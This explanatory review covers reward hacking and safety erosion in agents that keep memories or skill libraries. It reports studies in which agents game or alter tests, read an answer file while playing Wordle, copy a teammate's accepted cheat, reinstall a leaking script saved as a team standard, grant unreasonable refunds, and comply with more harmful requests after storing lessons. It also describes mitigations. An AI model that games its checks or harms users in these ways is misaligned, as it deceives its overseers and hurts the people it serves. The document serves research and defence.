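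McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that high reward in these tasks required gaming, whereas gamed episodes would probably be a small fraction of those in realistic training. The 97% therefore shows how readily a model finds a cheat when honest work gets no reward, not how often agents cheat in general. Some transcripts also contained no plan to deceive, and the model was trying to finish the open items.

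Reward hacking can also develop gradually, without the model obviously breaking a rule. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly revised essays using feedback and scores from a judge, which was the same model with a different prompt. People graded the essays by the same criteria, and a significant gap between their scores and the judge's counted as reward hacking. Other 2024 work on feedback loops looked for harmful side effects instead.

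### What newer models do

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. A program that follows the instructions therefore fails, and an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of software repairs, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised success on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. The effect on cheating is far smaller than in the checklist experiment, perhaps because these models already cheated often on their first submission.

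Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row with their memory intact. The agents also had access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Three of the five models read that file in some series, often only after several games. Once a model had read it, it almost always read it again, partly because it remembered where to find the answer. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated here, although both did in other games.

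### When memory makes an agent less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the ratings each action had received. In more than 60% of new cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action like those with high past ratings even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models acted unsafely without the records. The researchers wrote the records, so the test shows that models can follow misleading records but doesn't measure how often such records arise.

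In a simulation where the memory grew by itself, a customer service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. *MemEvoBench* (2026) applies this kind of pressure in a three-round test, where a simulated user criticises safe but costly answers and praises risky shortcuts.

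Safety can also decline when the memory contains no cheating. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models that had stored workflows or lessons only from harmless tasks. With ReasoningBank's lessons, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful web requests, up from 37%. With an equally long prompt that lacked the lessons, it carried out 38%, so the content of the lessons caused nearly all of the increase. Retrieving more lessons made the problem worse, and no model returned to its original level of safety as the memory grew.

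Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the cases they examined to lessons that describe how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. In others, the memory mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed harmful requests that it had previously failed at for technical reasons. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse some harmless requests.

A skill library can preserve harmful behavior more directly. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a skill can lose the context it was learned in, so a one-off workaround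 that bypasses a permission may become a general repair method.

Mao and colleagues gave an agent a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, deleted everything except its skill library, then gave it three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of an agent and a skill-writing method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The rate of harm averaged 13.1% across the combinations, compared with 1.5% when the earlier tasks had all been harmless.

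### Copying an accepted cheat

An agent can also learn a cheat from a record it didn't write. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests but let agents report a faulty test. When agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record contained a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The label meant only that the code had passed the visible tests.

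An agent that retries tasks is more likely to see its own earlier cheats. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the cheat came from a teammate.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of agents in teams still cheated. Most of this cheating seems to come from one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. Agents working alone also cheated when their instructions included it, in 30 of 68 cases.

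Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission and that the code itself supplies a method, which agents can still see after a cheat is rejected.

The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is much stronger for full transcripts than for written notes. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty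 test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Lessons that the agent never tests

A stored lesson can be wrong even when the agent hasn't cheated, and some wrong lessons keep the agent from discovering the mistake. Suppose a website's old search tool leads to success on 60% of tasks and its new one on 80%. An agent tries the new tool once, happens to fail, and writes a note that the new tool does not work. From then on it uses the old tool, so nothing it sees contradicts the note, and its successes seem to confirm it. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 often gave up on the best of five buttons in the same way.

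Linking the note to its transcript, as Lee and colleagues do, would show how little evidence supports it, but the transcript records a real failure and so does not refute the note. To test the note, the agent has to try the new tool again. If it does so on one task in ten, a success will refute the note after 12.5 tasks on average. If the note is true and the new tool never works, these tests lower the agent's success rate from 60% to 54% for as long as they continue. Bai and colleagues hide reflections on some attempts, which creates similar tests by chance.

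Retesting with the same faulty check does not work against reward hacking. A cheat that passed once will usually pass again, and each pass makes it look more reliable. The agent needs a better check.

### Better success signals

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating in ImpossibleBench almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person reduced performance less. It lowered GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's by much less. Strict instructions alone reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but it still cheated on 54% of the software repair tasks under similar instructions.

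Faulty checks are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, when asked to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, found a way on 22% of them. The models found different exploits for the same task, so fixing one flaw can leave others open. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) notes that an agent can also game tests it writes for itself, so self-written tests don't solve the problem. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.

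### Review and expiry of stored lessons

The easiest kind of review to add is a line in the prompt. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Unsafe choices based on past ratings fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Mao and colleagues' system, SafeEvolve, checks skills more thoroughly. When the agent writes a skill, a model looks for unsafe steps and deletes or narrows them. When the agent retrieves skills, the system ranks them by usefulness and risk. It also retires skills that have contributed to harm, look too risky or prove useless. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. The table gives percentages for the new session, averaged over two skill-writing methods.

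| Safeguard | Tasks where the agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Same controls, judged by usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3 | 5.3 | 60.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

Even the controls that ignored safety reduced harm by more than half, and agents completed more tasks with them. The full system reduced harm further but also removed steps that later tasks needed.

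Retirement is a form of expiry based on a skill's record, and the evidence for it is mixed. Without retirement, agents retrieved unsafe skills twice as often, but harm rose by only 1.3 percentage points, or about two tasks in 150, and agents completed far more tasks. Expiry by age is simpler. Du describes such fixed rules as predictable and easy to debug, but says they don't account for context. They could delete a rare but vital instruction, such as never to call the production database, as easily as an outdated one.

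### Tests over several attempts

A safety test has to include the memory an agent will use. Roth and colleagues count cheating over a whole series of games because cheating often starts only after the agent has gained experience. Mao and colleagues also run the same tasks with an empty library, which shows whether the harm comes from the library.

Developers also have to repeat such tests as the memory grows. Shao and colleagues tested their customer service agent every ten rounds. It still looked safe at round 50, but the refund that changed its behaviour came within the next ten rounds.
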